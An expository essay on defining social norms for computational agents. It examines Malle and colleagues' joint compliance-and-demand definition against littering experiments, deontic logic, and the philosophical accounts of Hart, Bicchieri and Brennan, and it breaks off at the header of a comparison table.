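# Social norms defined by compliance and mutual demand in computational models

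## What people do and what people demand

Social norms are the informal rules by which members of a group regulate one another's conduct, such as queuing at the counter, lowering your voice in a hospital ward, and not reading over a stranger's shoulder. Most people could not list the norms they obey on an ordinary day. Sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied norms for more than a century. Computer scientists have begun to study them more recently, because a robot that shelves books or serves coffee among people will have to take some of these rules into account. A program needs a definition of a norm, but existing definitions differ on whether a rule that people insist on but mostly break is a norm at all.

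Suppose that 90% of visitors to a public library's reading room silence their phones at the door. That number describes what people do. An observer could learn what the visitors approve and disapprove of by asking what they think of someone who lets a phone ring. Their demands on each other are separate from both, and show in a sign on the wall, a glare, a word to the librarian, or just the general assumption that the owner of a ringing phone owes the room an apology.

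The three usually go together, which is why people seldom bother to tell them apart, but they don't have to. The ninety visitors might silence their phones out of mere habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives tooth brushing as an example of this kind: nearly everyone does it in the morning, and nobody does it because they expect others to. Disapproval without demand is also easy to imagine. A visitor may wince at the ringtone and say nothing, perhaps because it is risky to tell off a stranger; Song, Molho and Van Lange point out that people who sanction others may get a mixed reception themselves. (The silence is ambiguous, of course. The visitor may make no demand, or may make one and keep it quiet.)

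People's phone use can conflict with their opinions about it. 9to5Google's *82% think it’s rude to use a smartphone at a social gathering* (2015) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 82% of American adults said that using phones in company at least occasionally hurts the conversation. In the same survey, 89% said they had used their own phone the last time they were with others. The word "rude" in the headline is stronger than the wording of the survey question, and some of the phone use was part of the occasion, since 45% had posted a photo or video of the gathering. Even so, the two figures suggest a gap between opinion and conduct. Neither figure measures demand, because neither shows how many of the 82% would ask a friend to put the phone away.

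Sociologists drew similar distinctions long ago. In 1965, Gibbs treated a group's evaluations of a behaviour, its expectations about it and its reactions to it as separate dimensions, and combined them to get nineteen types of norm. In their encyclopedia article *Norms*, Williams and Gibbs use the word only for a shared standard of desirable behaviour, not for a statistical average of what people do.

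### The littering experiments

Psychologists mostly use two terms for norms, both taken from a set of experiments on littering. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued that researchers' results disagreed because they used "norm" for two different things. A **descriptive norm** is what most people in a group do. It influences people because the majority's behaviour looks like good evidence of what is sensible. An **injunctive norm** is what people in the group approve or disapprove of, and it works through the prospect of social reward or punishment. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that when the two conflict, a person will follow whichever one they are focusing on.

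Their first experiment took place in the parking garage of a university-affiliated hospital. The experimenters covered the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups for some of the 139 visitors returning to their cars, and cleaned it for the rest. On the way, each visitor met an accomplice. Half the time the accomplice dropped a large handbill in plain view to draw the visitor's attention to the state of the floor, and otherwise the accomplice walked past. Each visitor then found an identical handbill under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, and a hidden observer noted whether the visitor left the handbill on the ground or in the car.

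On the littered floor 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean floor. The gap was wider when the accomplice had drawn attention to the floor by littering (54% against 6%) than when the accomplice had just walked by (32% against 14%). On the clean floor, visitors littered less after watching someone litter, apparently because the accomplice's lone handbill made them notice how clean everything else was. If people merely copied what they saw, they would have littered more. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledge that the fall from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant taken alone, though the overall pattern was.

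The experimenters switched the garage between clean and dirty in two-hour blocks. Conduct changed a great deal, even though American disapproval of littering presumably did not. For a definition of social norms, the stable disapproval is what matters.

One day, the wind blew the experimenters' litter against a wall, so that it looked as if somebody had swept it up, and almost no one littered. Cialdini and colleagues therefore swept the litter into three piles in a later experiment with 127 visitors. The piles were a sign that many people littered there and also that someone minded. Among visitors whose attention the accomplice had drawn to the floor, 18% littered when the litter was in piles, compared with 45% when it was scattered.

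Not all of these findings have been replicated successfully. In another of the 1990 experiments, 10.7% of residents in a student dormitory littered when the floor was clean, but only 3.6% did when a single, very conspicuous watermelon rind lay there. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct as tested by Cialdini*, ran two field experiments and an online one, with 1,798 participants in total. They again found less littering in clean places than in dirty ones, but a single piece of litter increased littering to about the level seen with a fully littered floor. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating*, replied that this result fits poorly with other research on norms and with the replicators' own follow-up study.

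That dispute is mainly about attention and doesn't undermine the distinction between the two kinds of norm. But Bergquist and colleagues also noticed that the injunctive norm against littering seemed to weaken as litter piled up. Similarly, Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed online participants videos of littered places and found that people expected more disapproval for littering beside a single piece of litter than in a place already full of it. So conduct can affect approval, or at least people's impression of what others approve of, and approval may affect conduct in turn.

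### "Is" and "ought"

The psychologists' distinction goes back to an older one in philosophy. In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher Hume remarked that writers on morality move without notice from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He found it "altogether inconceivable" how the "ought" could follow from the "is". Philosophers still argue over how much he meant by this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no set of purely factual premises entails a moral conclusion. Others take Hume to mean only that people cannot discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without first feeling some approval or disapproval. The library example needs only a modest version of Hume's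 point. If ninety visitors silence their phones, that alone does not make it wrong for the other ten to let theirs ring, and if it is wrong, that does not make it rare.

People who build models of norms can confuse ought-statements with factual claims about which oughts people uphold. "Visitors ought to silence their phones" is an ought-statement, whereas "Visitors to this library demand that phones be silent" is a factual claim that a survey could confirm or refute, even though it reports an ought. Compliance and demand are both facts about a community, so a program that estimates them describes which oughts a group upholds without deriving an "ought" from an "is". A model of social norms doesn't have to address whether the group is right to uphold them.

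### Obligatory, optional, impermissible

Logicians express the "ought" side of norms in deontic logic, which studies what follows from claims about duty and permission. It became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951. Its basic device is the deontic operator, a symbol that attaches to a description of an action and marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. One operator is enough to define the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. If O(p) means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ means "not", then O(¬p) means that p is forbidden, and ¬O(¬p) means that p is permitted.

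| Status of p | Definition | Meaning | In a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(p) | p is required | silencing a phone |
| Impermissible | O(¬p) | not doing p is required | shouting |
| Optional | ¬O(p) and ¬O(¬p) | neither is required | sitting by the window |
| Permissible | ¬O(¬p) | obligatory or optional | silencing a phone, sitting by the window |
| Omissible | ¬O(p) | optional or impermissible | sitting by the window, shouting |

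In what logicians call the traditional threefold classification, every action has exactly one of three statuses: obligatory, optional or impermissible. Two broader labels are useful when someone knows only part of an action's status. "Permissible" covers obligatory and optional actions, and "omissible" covers optional and impermissible ones. For example, a visitor who reads "Photography allowed" learns that photography is permissible, but the sign does not strictly rule out the unlikely case that it is obligatory.

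The scheme assumes that nothing is both obligatory and impermissible, but real communities can violate this assumption. If half of a concert audience insists on applause between movements and the other half insists on silence, the scheme cannot classify what the audience as a whole demands.

A group can warmly approve of an optional act, and the encyclopedia entry warns against reading "optional" as "indifferent". Helping a stranger find a book is optional, but the other visitors will think well of anyone who does it. The threefold classification therefore tracks what a group demands more closely than what it approves of.

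Deontic operators resemble the logician's "necessarily" and "possibly" in most ways, but they lack two of the principles that hold for those words. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. But something obligatory may not happen, and something that happens may not be permissible. Both differences reflect the gap between "is" and "ought". The formula O(p) therefore doesn't specify how many people comply, and a modeler who wants that information has to add it separately.

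### What a machine needs from a definition

People manage without a definition of "norm", but the designer of an artificial agent needs one because it determines what the agent should treat as evidence, what it has to store, and when it acts.

An agent cannot identify norms just by counting how often people do something, because some common behaviour is not demanded by anyone. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give the example of beachgoers in hot weather, who eat a lot of ice cream and also queue for it, though only the queueing is governed by a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because people who comply with them usually do nothing observable. For example, people obeying a rule against shouting look much like people who are reading. If the definition of a norm includes demand, the agent can also look for evidence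 such as signs, instructions and reproaches.

The definition should also specify whose demands count. In a November 2024 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder*, 89% of adults aged 65 and over said that cursing out loud in public is rarely or never acceptable, compared with 38% of adults under 30. A robot that learned norms in a retirement home would therefore learn a different rule from one that learned them on a campus.

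An agent that stores only how often people do something will misjudge behaviours that are common but condemned. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) give the example of cheating, which is quite common but which few people would call permissible. Malle and colleagues want the agent to store estimates of both the proportion of people who obey a norm and how strongly the community demands obedience. They also object to systems that learn only by imitating the people around them or from rewards and punishments. Such a system can choose the highest-scoring action, but it has no rule it could state to a puzzled human, and it cannot detect when two rules conflict.

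How a norm is defined affects how an agent acts, and so affects the people around it. In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose, a prescription gives the agent a new goal, a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal it already has, and a permission leaves its goals unchanged. Suppose a robot that beeps as it works is in a library where nearly everyone demands quiet but half the visitors make noise. If a norm requires compliance as well as demand, it is doubtful that the library has a norm of quiet, and without one the robot acquires no goal of keeping quiet. If demand is enough, the robot should mute itself at once.

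Malle and colleagues treat an instruction as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand it of each other. Olson and Forbus instead store two separate values, one for how a community judges a behaviour and one for how common the behaviour is, and allow the two to differ.

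## The joint definition, clause by clause

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, some action A in a context C, on condition that "a sufficient number of individuals" in the community follow the instruction (the **compliance condition**) and "demand of each other" to follow it (the **demand condition**). This is a **joint definition** because an instruction has to meet both conditions at once. Malle and colleagues call the two conditions the prevalence component and the normative demand component.

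The sentence reads easily, but a programmer who tried to apply it would have to make a decision at nearly every word.

### Where the wording comes from

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015, also cited as 2017) gave an earlier definition in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, describing what goes on in one agent's mind when it has a norm. They accept in a note that, on this definition, an agent can hold an "illusory norm", which the community neither follows nor expects anyone to follow. For example, a new employee has an illusory norm if he wrongly believes that the whole office wears ties on Mondays and expects him to do the same.

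In the 2019 definition, whether a norm exists now depends on what the community's members do and demand, not on what any one agent believes about them. The paper cites the earlier chapter as a source for this definition, along with books by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues.

Vasanth Sarathy, a computer scientist at Tufts University, took up the definition in his 2020 dissertation. He had already worked with Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil on *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz, Kenett and colleagues, 2017). When Olson and Forbus reject the joint requirement, they quote it from Sarathy's dissertation and trace it to the chapter published in 2017. But their quotation matches the 2019 paper word for word, except for the numerals that label the two conditions.

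Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) then reworded the sentence in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, putting demand before compliance. The order makes no logical difference, since an instruction still has to meet both conditions. They also wrote that people demand compliance "to a certain degree", which lets the definition distinguish a suggestion from a strict requirement.

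### Instruction, action and context

In the joint definition, unlike in everyday speech, an instruction doesn't have to come from anybody. Nobody in particular decided that people should queue, for example. An instruction is only the content, "do this" or "don't do this", and it becomes a norm when enough people follow it and demand that others follow it too. "Take your shoes off at the door" can therefore be a norm in one household and not in the one next door.

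Malle and colleagues use "action" to cover physical acts, mental acts, omissions, and bringing about an outcome. This breadth seems right, because people make demands on one another's thoughts. Jurors, for example, are expected to keep an open mind until they have heard both sides. But it is hard to see how anyone would count the jurors who comply.

The context matters because the same act can be forbidden in a library and welcome in a stadium. Malle and colleagues warn that writing this as C → O(A), "if the context is C, then A is obligatory", has unattractive properties in reasoning about duties. One is that logicians treat an "if–then" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so "if you are in the library, you must shout" would be true for somebody standing in the car park. They suggest instead treating obligation as a relation between an action and a context, D(A, C), where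 D stands for any deontic operator.

For the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues studied how closely people tie norms to particular contexts. They showed 80 online participants pictures of everyday places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each participant had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most frequent answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

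These figures probably exaggerate how much rules differ between places. With a minute to type, people are likely to list what sets a place apart, and few will write that one shouldn't hit anybody on the beach. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 100 participants directly whether particular actions were prescribed or prohibited in a place. Participants rejected prescriptions taken from other places' lists only about half of the time, so people evidently recognise more rules in a place than they think to mention.

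### Two thresholds

Malle and colleagues state the definition only in words. To write it as a formula, take a group G, and let *f* be the share of its members who follow the instruction in context C and *d* the share who demand that others follow it. The letters *s* and *t* stand for two thresholds, which are likewise not in the original:

> The instruction to do A (or not to do A) in context C is a norm of group G if and only if *f* ≥ *s* and *d* ≥ *t*.

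The paper's two examples come from a coffee shop. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so this is a widespread preference and not a norm. Getting in line to order is a norm, because people expect it of each other. Suppose the shop has 100 regular customers and both thresholds are 50%. The figures below are invented, and the salt example is not from the paper.

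| Instruction | Follow it (*f*) | Demand it (*d*) | Norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in line to order | 96% | 85% | yes |
| Put milk in your coffee | 65% | 1% | no |
| Do not put salt in your coffee | 99% | 2% | no |

A high score on one condition cannot make up for a low score on the other. Avoiding salt in coffee fails the joint definition because hardly anyone cares whether other people put salt in theirs. It would pass a test that only required the average of *f* and *d* to reach 50%, since its average is 50.5%.

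The verdicts on queueing and milk hold for most thresholds. Queueing meets the definition unless *s* is above 96% or *t* is above 85%, and milk fails to meet it unless *t* is 1% or lower. The two examples are therefore useful for explaining the definition but don't test it much.

### Whom to count

The 2019 paper gives no figure for "sufficient". In the earlier chapter, Malle and colleagues note that it will typically be a majority but may vary with the community and the type of norm. The 2019 paper comes closest in a passage on prevalence, where they write that most members of a community comply with a genuine norm. They add that members are aware of this collective compliance, which would be a third condition if they meant it as one. They don't say whether most members also have to make the demand.

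A vague threshold isn't a serious fault in a definition, since people use vague words like "crowd" without trouble. Other gaps matter more because they change what a program would have to measure.

The definition doesn't specify how consistently someone must comply to count as a follower. Malle and colleagues write that members follow a norm "with a certain degree of consistency", which puts another threshold inside the compliance condition. Consider two hypothetical offices of 100 people each, where everyone uses the coffee machine equally often and is supposed to clean it afterwards. In the first office, everyone cleans it four times out of five. In the second, 80 people always clean it and 20 never do. An observer would see an 80% cleaning rate in both offices. But if a follower must comply at least nine times out of ten, the second office has 80 followers and the first has none.

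The definition also leaves unclear whether the same people have to follow the instruction and demand it. The grammar suggests that they do, since one "sufficient number of individuals" is the subject of both verbs. Suppose that six of the ten residents in a shared house wash up after themselves, and six demand that everybody wash up. Anywhere from two to six residents could be doing both. If a norm needs a majority who do both, the house has a norm only if the same six residents wash up and demand it, although *f* and *d* are 60% in every case. The formula above counts followers and demanders separately. This fits better with the rest of the paper, in which Malle and colleagues want an agent to estimate prevalence and demand as separate quantities.

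The phrase "of each other" is hard to apply when one group acts and another makes the demands. For example, patients want surgeons to wash their hands, but very few patients ever perform surgery. The simplest remedy is to calculate *f* among the people who are ever in a position to follow the instruction, here the surgeons, and *d* among everyone in the hospital. The demand is then not strictly mutual, but hand-washing still seems no less of a norm.

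In the 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues write a norm as a list of five items, ⟨S, C, A, D*f*, P⟩: the community, the context, the action, a deontic operator with a number *f* for the force with which people demand the action, and a number for how far the community obeys. The list sets no minimum for either number, so an instruction that 5% of people obey fits the format as well as one that 95% obey. A robot that stores norms this way doesn't need to specify what "sufficient" means, but its designers have also dropped the condition that made the definition a joint one.

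### Preferences, habits and values

The demand condition separates norms from preferences, goals and collective habits. Bicchieri makes a similar distinction in *Diagnosing Norms*. Her example is that people use umbrellas in the rain whatever their friends do. She asks whether people's conduct depends on other people, whereas Malle and colleagues ask whether people make demands. The answers can differ, because someone may wash their hands after using the toilet whether or not anyone else does, and still insist that everyone should.

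Malle and colleagues also say that values such as fairness, freedom and dignity govern many possible actions across many contexts, while a norm is an instruction to act in a particular context. This distinction is less clear than it sounds. In the 2020 chapter, they give "showing respect" as an example of an abstract norm, and honesty and loyalty as examples of values. It isn't obvious why respect and honesty should be classified differently.

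The compliance condition excludes instructions that people demand of one another but mostly ignore, though Malle and colleagues give no example of one when they set out the definition. It does not exclude common habits such as putting milk in coffee or using an umbrella.

### Existing, knowing, complying

Malle and colleagues define norms, norm representations and norm compliance separately, because an agent may not know about a norm that exists, or may know about it and not comply. A norm exists when people in the community meet both conditions. An agent has a norm representation when it knows that they do. It shows norm compliance when it also tries to follow the instruction *because* the two conditions hold.

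Complying with a norm and having a representation of it can occur separately. A tourist who wanders to the back of the line to read the menu complies without any representation of the norm, while someone who grew up with queues may still push in.

"Knows" seems too strong, and "believes" would have been better. Nobody can know something false, so the employee with the Monday tie would have no norm representation, and it would be harder to explain why he put the tie on. The 2015 chapter covered his case, and the 2019 paper also allows that a person's belief about how many others comply may be wrong.

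The word "because" also narrows the definition. Many people queue out of habit, or because they think it is fair. *Why people follow rules*, by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants in all. In the baseline experiments, between 55% and 70% of participants conformed to an arbitrary rule that cost them something, although they acted alone and anonymously and breaking the rule would have hurt no one. Gächter and colleagues count social expectations among the possible causes of conformity, along with intrinsic respect for rules, so participants may still have had other people in mind. But any who obeyed simply because it was a rule would not be complying with a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense.

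In the compliance condition, "follow" can only mean that people do what the instruction says, whatever their reasons, and everyone who does so counts towards *f*. If it meant "follow because enough people follow and demand", nobody could follow an instruction until enough people already did, so a norm could persist once established but could never start.

### Demand without sanctions

People who break norms often face criticism, isolation or punishment, and some theorists make such sanctions part of what a norm is. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition and treat them as a frequent result of the demand. They argue that a norm can exist even if the community has never needed sanctions to uphold it. For example, a coffee shop can have a norm against cutting the line even if nobody has ever cut it. They also remark that people express disapproval less often in societies with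 high compliance. If so, someone who relied only on sanctions to identify norms could miss those that work best.

A theorist who favours sanctions could reasonably reply that the customers *would* object if somebody pushed in, but a readiness to object is hard to tell apart from a demand. In practice, sanctions and demands also overlap a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* counts correction, explicit criticism and disapproving body language as forms of enforcement or punishment. A glare at a queue-jumper is then a sanction, and it is also about the best evidence that somebody demands queueing.

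Demands and sanctions differ partly in timing. A sign that reads "Please queue here" expresses a demand before anyone acts, whereas a sanction follows an act. Malle and colleagues want an agent to use both kinds of evidence, so that a warning and an angry shout would each raise its estimate of how strongly the community demands compliance. A sanction can be evidence of a demand without being part of the definition of one, just as a fever is evidence of infection without defining it.

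### Permissions

Malle and colleagues list permissions as a type of norm, alongside prescriptions and prohibitions. But "You may sit by the window" isn't an instruction, because it doesn't tell anyone to do or avoid anything. The two conditions don't fit it either. If following a permission means not violating it, everybody follows it, since it can't be violated. If following it means making use of it, *f* is the share of people who choose to sit by the window. And nobody demands that others sit by the window, because then sitting there would not be optional.

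Counting permissions as norms conflicts with an example from Malle and colleagues. They use customers putting milk in their coffee to illustrate something that is *not* a norm, but customers are permitted to do this, so it would count as one.

One could read a permission as an instruction to everybody else. "You may breastfeed here" would then mean that other customers must not object, which they can follow and demand of each other. This reading works for permissions that somebody might contest, but it is less convincing for milk, which nobody tries to prevent.

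The other solution is to say that a permission marks the absence of a norm. One scale that Malle and colleagues describe in the 2020 chapter lends some support to this view. It runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, with permissions at 0, where there is no demand in either direction. An agent would still need to store permissions to know what it is free to do, but they would no longer have to satisfy the definition of a norm.

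Olson and Forbus take "You can eat on the bus" to mean that eating there is optional, and they reserve "injunctive norm" for behaviour that is obligatory or impermissible. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) defines a norm more broadly, as "an evaluative judgment of a behavior". A judgement that something is optional meets that definition, because the definition does not require a norm to be an instruction or require anyone to follow it.

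### Prohibitions

Prohibitions are instructions, so they fit the wording, but compliance with them is hard to count. People who obey a ban usually do nothing an observer could see. Moreover, almost everybody is refraining from almost everything at any given moment. The 99% of customers who leave salt out of their coffee are "complying" with a prohibition that nobody has ever thought of. If this counts as compliance, nearly every prohibition meets the compliance condition, and only the demand condition separates the prohibitions that are norms from those that are not.

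A stricter count would include only people who had an occasion to break the rule. Suppose 1,000 people walk through a parking garage, 100 of them are carrying rubbish, and 40 drop it on the floor. Compliance with the ban on littering is 96% among everyone and 60% among those carrying rubbish. The stricter figure is more informative but harder to get, because an observer has to know who had something to drop. The psychologists who ran the littering experiments solved this by putting a handbill on every windscreen, but a robot can't usually arrange that. Malle and colleagues expect that its designer will have to give it a starting estimate of compliance, which it can then correct by watching people and asking them.

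With the stricter count, the compliance condition can exclude a prohibition, sometimes with odd results. In the first littering experiment, 89% of visitors kept their handbill off the floor when the garage was clean and 59% when it was dirty. If the threshold for compliance were 75%, the garage would have had a norm against littering only when it was clean. Because the experimenters switched it between clean and dirty every two hours, the norm would have come and gone several times a day. Malle and colleagues could reply that compliance should be measured over a longer period, or that a clean garage and a dirty one are different contexts. Either reply would work, but the definition doesn't settle which is right.

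## Whether a norm must be followed in order to exist

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have a rule that its members don't follow. Under the joint definition it can't, because of the compliance condition. Malle and colleagues cite both Bicchieri and Brennan and colleagues for their definition, but it looks most like an older account by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart needed an account of ordinary social rules to explain what law is in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

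### Hart's practice theory

In *Sovereign and Subject*, the book's fourth chapter, Hart compares a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with its rule that men take off their hats in church. In both cases, most of the group regularly do the same thing. With the rule, members also criticise anyone who departs from the pattern and put pressure on anyone who seems about to. Apart from a few hardened offenders, they regard this criticism as justified, even when it is directed at them. At least some of them also treat the pattern as a standard for the whole group, which Hart calls the internal aspect of the rule. Chess players, for example, all move the queen the same way and think anyone who moves it differently has done something wrong.

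Philosophers call this the practice theory of rules because it treats a rule as made up of a social practice. General conduct corresponds to the compliance condition, and the critical attitude, which people show partly through "demands for conformity", corresponds to the demand condition. Hart, too, sets no exact threshold for how many people must treat the pattern as a standard, which he thinks is no more definite than how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

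In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart adds that people speak of an "obligation" only when the demand for conformity is insistent and the pressure on offenders is great. Saying "you was" breaks a rule of grammar, but nobody would call it a breach of duty. Malle and colleagues also allow the strength of the demand to vary when they write that people demand compliance to a certain degree.

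Hart also requires members to accept the demands as legitimate, which the joint definition does not. He points out that a gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to. If a gang makes the residents of a street collect protection money from each other, everyone may pay and demand payment from the neighbours while thinking the arrangement is outrageous. Paying is then a norm under the joint definition but not under Hart's account.

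### Duties without practices

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the practice theory in his 1972 article *Social Rules and Legal Theory*. As Stavropoulos (2017) explains, Dworkin was criticizing both Hart's general account of obligation and the theory of law that depended on it.

One of Dworkin's objections is that people assert duties that no practice supports. A vegetarian may say that people have a duty not to kill animals for food, while knowing that most of the neighbours eat meat. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* (Adams, 2021) discusses duties to future generations as a similar case. These examples do little to undermine a definition of *social* norms, because the vegetarian is making an ought-statement, not describing what the neighbours demand.

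Dworkin also argued that a practice doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow it. If all the men in a church take off their hats, it doesn't follow that a newcomer ought to. The practice may help justify a rule, for instance because wearing a hat there has come to give offence, but then the justification creates the duty. Joseph Raz likewise objected that Hart's practice theory deprives rules of their normative character. According to *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, philosophers widely consider the theory a failure, partly for this reason. A modeller who only wants to record which rules a group upholds can set this objection aside.

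Raz also objected that Hart cannot distinguish a rule from a reason that most people happen to accept, and this objection is harder to set aside. Adams gives the example of standing back from the kerb. People generally do it and may tell off somebody who doesn't, but prudence explains both without any rule. Yet the joint definition counts standing back as a norm if enough people "demand" it of others.

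Hart replied in a postscript published after his death, conceding that his theory fits only conventional rules, which people accept partly because the rest of the group conforms. It does not fit a shared morality. If every villager avoids lying because each independently thinks it wrong, each would presumably go on avoiding it even if the others started lying.

Hart did not accept that a rule needs good moral grounds to exist, which is the view he took Dworkin to be proposing. Some societies have had rules that barred people of a certain colour from parks and beaches, even though those rules had no moral justification. Hart added that people may accept a rule out of deference to tradition or a wish to fit in, while half realising that it is objectionable.

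### The right to complain

The kerb example raises the question of what distinguishes a demand from advice. If I think you ought to stand further back from the traffic, I can say so, but my opinion alone doesn't give me the standing to rebuke you. Margaret Gilbert took up a closely related question in a 1999 paper, arguing that Hart's account of social rules had not explained where members of a group get that standing.

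According to the summary in *What are social norms?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2026), Gilbert holds that a social norm exists when people are jointly committed to accept an obligation as a body. This commitment means that each party owes conformity to the others, so each is entitled to demand it. Gilbert's best-known illustration is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other can complain as a companion, which a stranger on the same path could not do.

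Requiring members of a group to commit themselves as a body would separate norms from prudent habits, but it seems too strict for loose groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the London Underground, where passengers stand on the right of the escalator and tut at people who block the left. These passengers are a constantly changing crowd, so it seems implausible that they have made any such commitment.

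Dietrich and Spiekermann propose that a norm exists when enough members of a group have communicated to enough others, even by a tut or a pointed "excuse me", that they want something to be obligatory. To show why private attitudes are not enough, they imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that everyone else expects a certain behaviour. The members wake up believing the dream, and begin to expect the behaviour of each other and to do it themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann say this group has no norm, because its members have not yet communicated these expectations to each other. Whether the group has a norm under the joint definition depends on whether people can "demand" something silently, which Malle and colleagues' wording leaves open.

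### Bicchieri's conditions

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, builds norms out of preferences and beliefs. Her definition covers only "mixed-motive" situations, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A rule R for such a situation is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of the population meets two conditions:

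1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and applies to this kind of situation.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to conform to R on condition that (a) she believes that enough people conform to it, and either (b) she believes that enough people expect her to conform, or (b′) she believes that enough people expect her to conform, prefer that she does, and may sanction her behaviour.

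Bicchieri calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the beliefs in (b) and (b′) normative expectations. (b′) is for people who need the prospect of reward or punishment. As she explains in *Diagnosing Norms*, to "prefer" something here means that one would choose it all things considered, so a person who adores chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla.

The conditions so far determine whether a norm exists. A population *follows* the norm if enough of these people also believe that the conditions in (a) and either (b) or (b′) hold, and therefore prefer to conform. Bicchieri states that a rule can be a social norm in a population that is not currently following it.

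In a hypothetical office, 100 people share a kitchen. Eighty of them know the rule that you wash your own mug, and would follow it if they thought most of the others did so and expected it of them. After a month of dirty sinks, all eighty conclude that nobody else washes their mugs, so they stop washing their own. Their conditional preferences have not changed, so the office still has the norm by Bicchieri's conditions, but not by the joint definition, because nobody follows it.

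The eighty may give up at different times, because in Bicchieri's account each person has her own threshold for how many others must conform. One colleague may stop conforming when a quarter of the mugs are dirty, and another only when half are. The joint definition instead sets a single compliance threshold for the whole group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, the same norm can exist with complete compliance or none. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Bicchieri's version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who cares only about the payoff will defect whatever the other player does. But someone with a conditional preference for cooperating prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Two players with this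 preference will both cooperate if they expect cooperation and both defect if they expect defection. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and under Bicchieri's conditions the same norm exists in both.

Bicchieri isn't entirely consistent about this. Earlier in the chapter she writes that a norm's "very existence" depends on enough people expecting others to follow it, but her formal conditions require only a preference that depends on such an expectation. By the first, stricter standard, the office lost its norm when the eighty stopped expecting clean mugs.

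Neither reading requires anyone to comply, however, because expectations can be false. Bicchieri's example is a norm against premarital sex. People cannot directly observe whether others obey it, so they judge by visible consequences such as teenage pregnancies. If couples avoid pregnancy, the whole community may keep believing that nearly everyone abstains.

Her account doesn't require actual demands either. She describes women who wear a veil although most of them dislike it and don't think women ought to wear one. Each wears it because she believes enough other people think she ought to. The norm then depends on people believing that others demand compliance, whether or not anyone does.

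### Shared attitudes

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood leave conduct out of the definition of a norm. According to Gaus's (2014) review of the same title, they hold that a principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion have these attitudes. Normative attitudes include the belief that people ought to do something, the expectation that they will do as they ought, and reactions such as resentment and guilt.

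Brennan and colleagues argue against requiring compliance by imagining a people they call the "Moldovans". All Moldovans judge that one should not urinate in public swimming pools. They know that the others agree, they disapprove of anyone who does it, and they feel guilty about doing it themselves. But they all do it, each mistakenly believing that the others don't. Brennan and colleagues think it obvious that the Moldovans have a norm, and conclude that a norm doesn't have to be followed to exist.

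Disapproval affects behavior in such a group. Lawless explains in *Social Norms and Social Practices* that, on this account, disapproval is why people take trouble to hide their violations. The Moldovans, for example, presumably don't violate the norm openly.

Brennan and colleagues connect social norms with practice in another way, by distinguishing social norms from moral norms according to how members justify them. Oxford dons pass the port to the left, and think they ought to, at least partly because that is the done thing at Oxford. People who hold a moral norm need not justify it by appeal to common practice. But "the done thing" here means what the dons believe the practice to be, and they could be wrong.

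Attitudes of this kind are broader than demands. Brennan and colleagues think the core function of norms is to make people accountable, so that they can demand things of one another. Gaus doubts that their conditions guarantee this. His counterexample is that he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold sushi fans to account for it. A town of people like Gaus, all aware of each other's disapproval, would satisfy both conditions for a norm against eating sushi without anybody demanding anything.

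Neither of the philosophical accounts that Malle and colleagues cite requires actual compliance for a norm to exist. Both support the idea that a norm is more than a regularity in behaviour, and Bicchieri gives beliefs about compliance a large role. Anyone defending the compliance condition needs a different source or a separate argument.

| Account | What makes something a norm | Must enough people comply? | Must enough people demand it? |
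|---|---|---|---|
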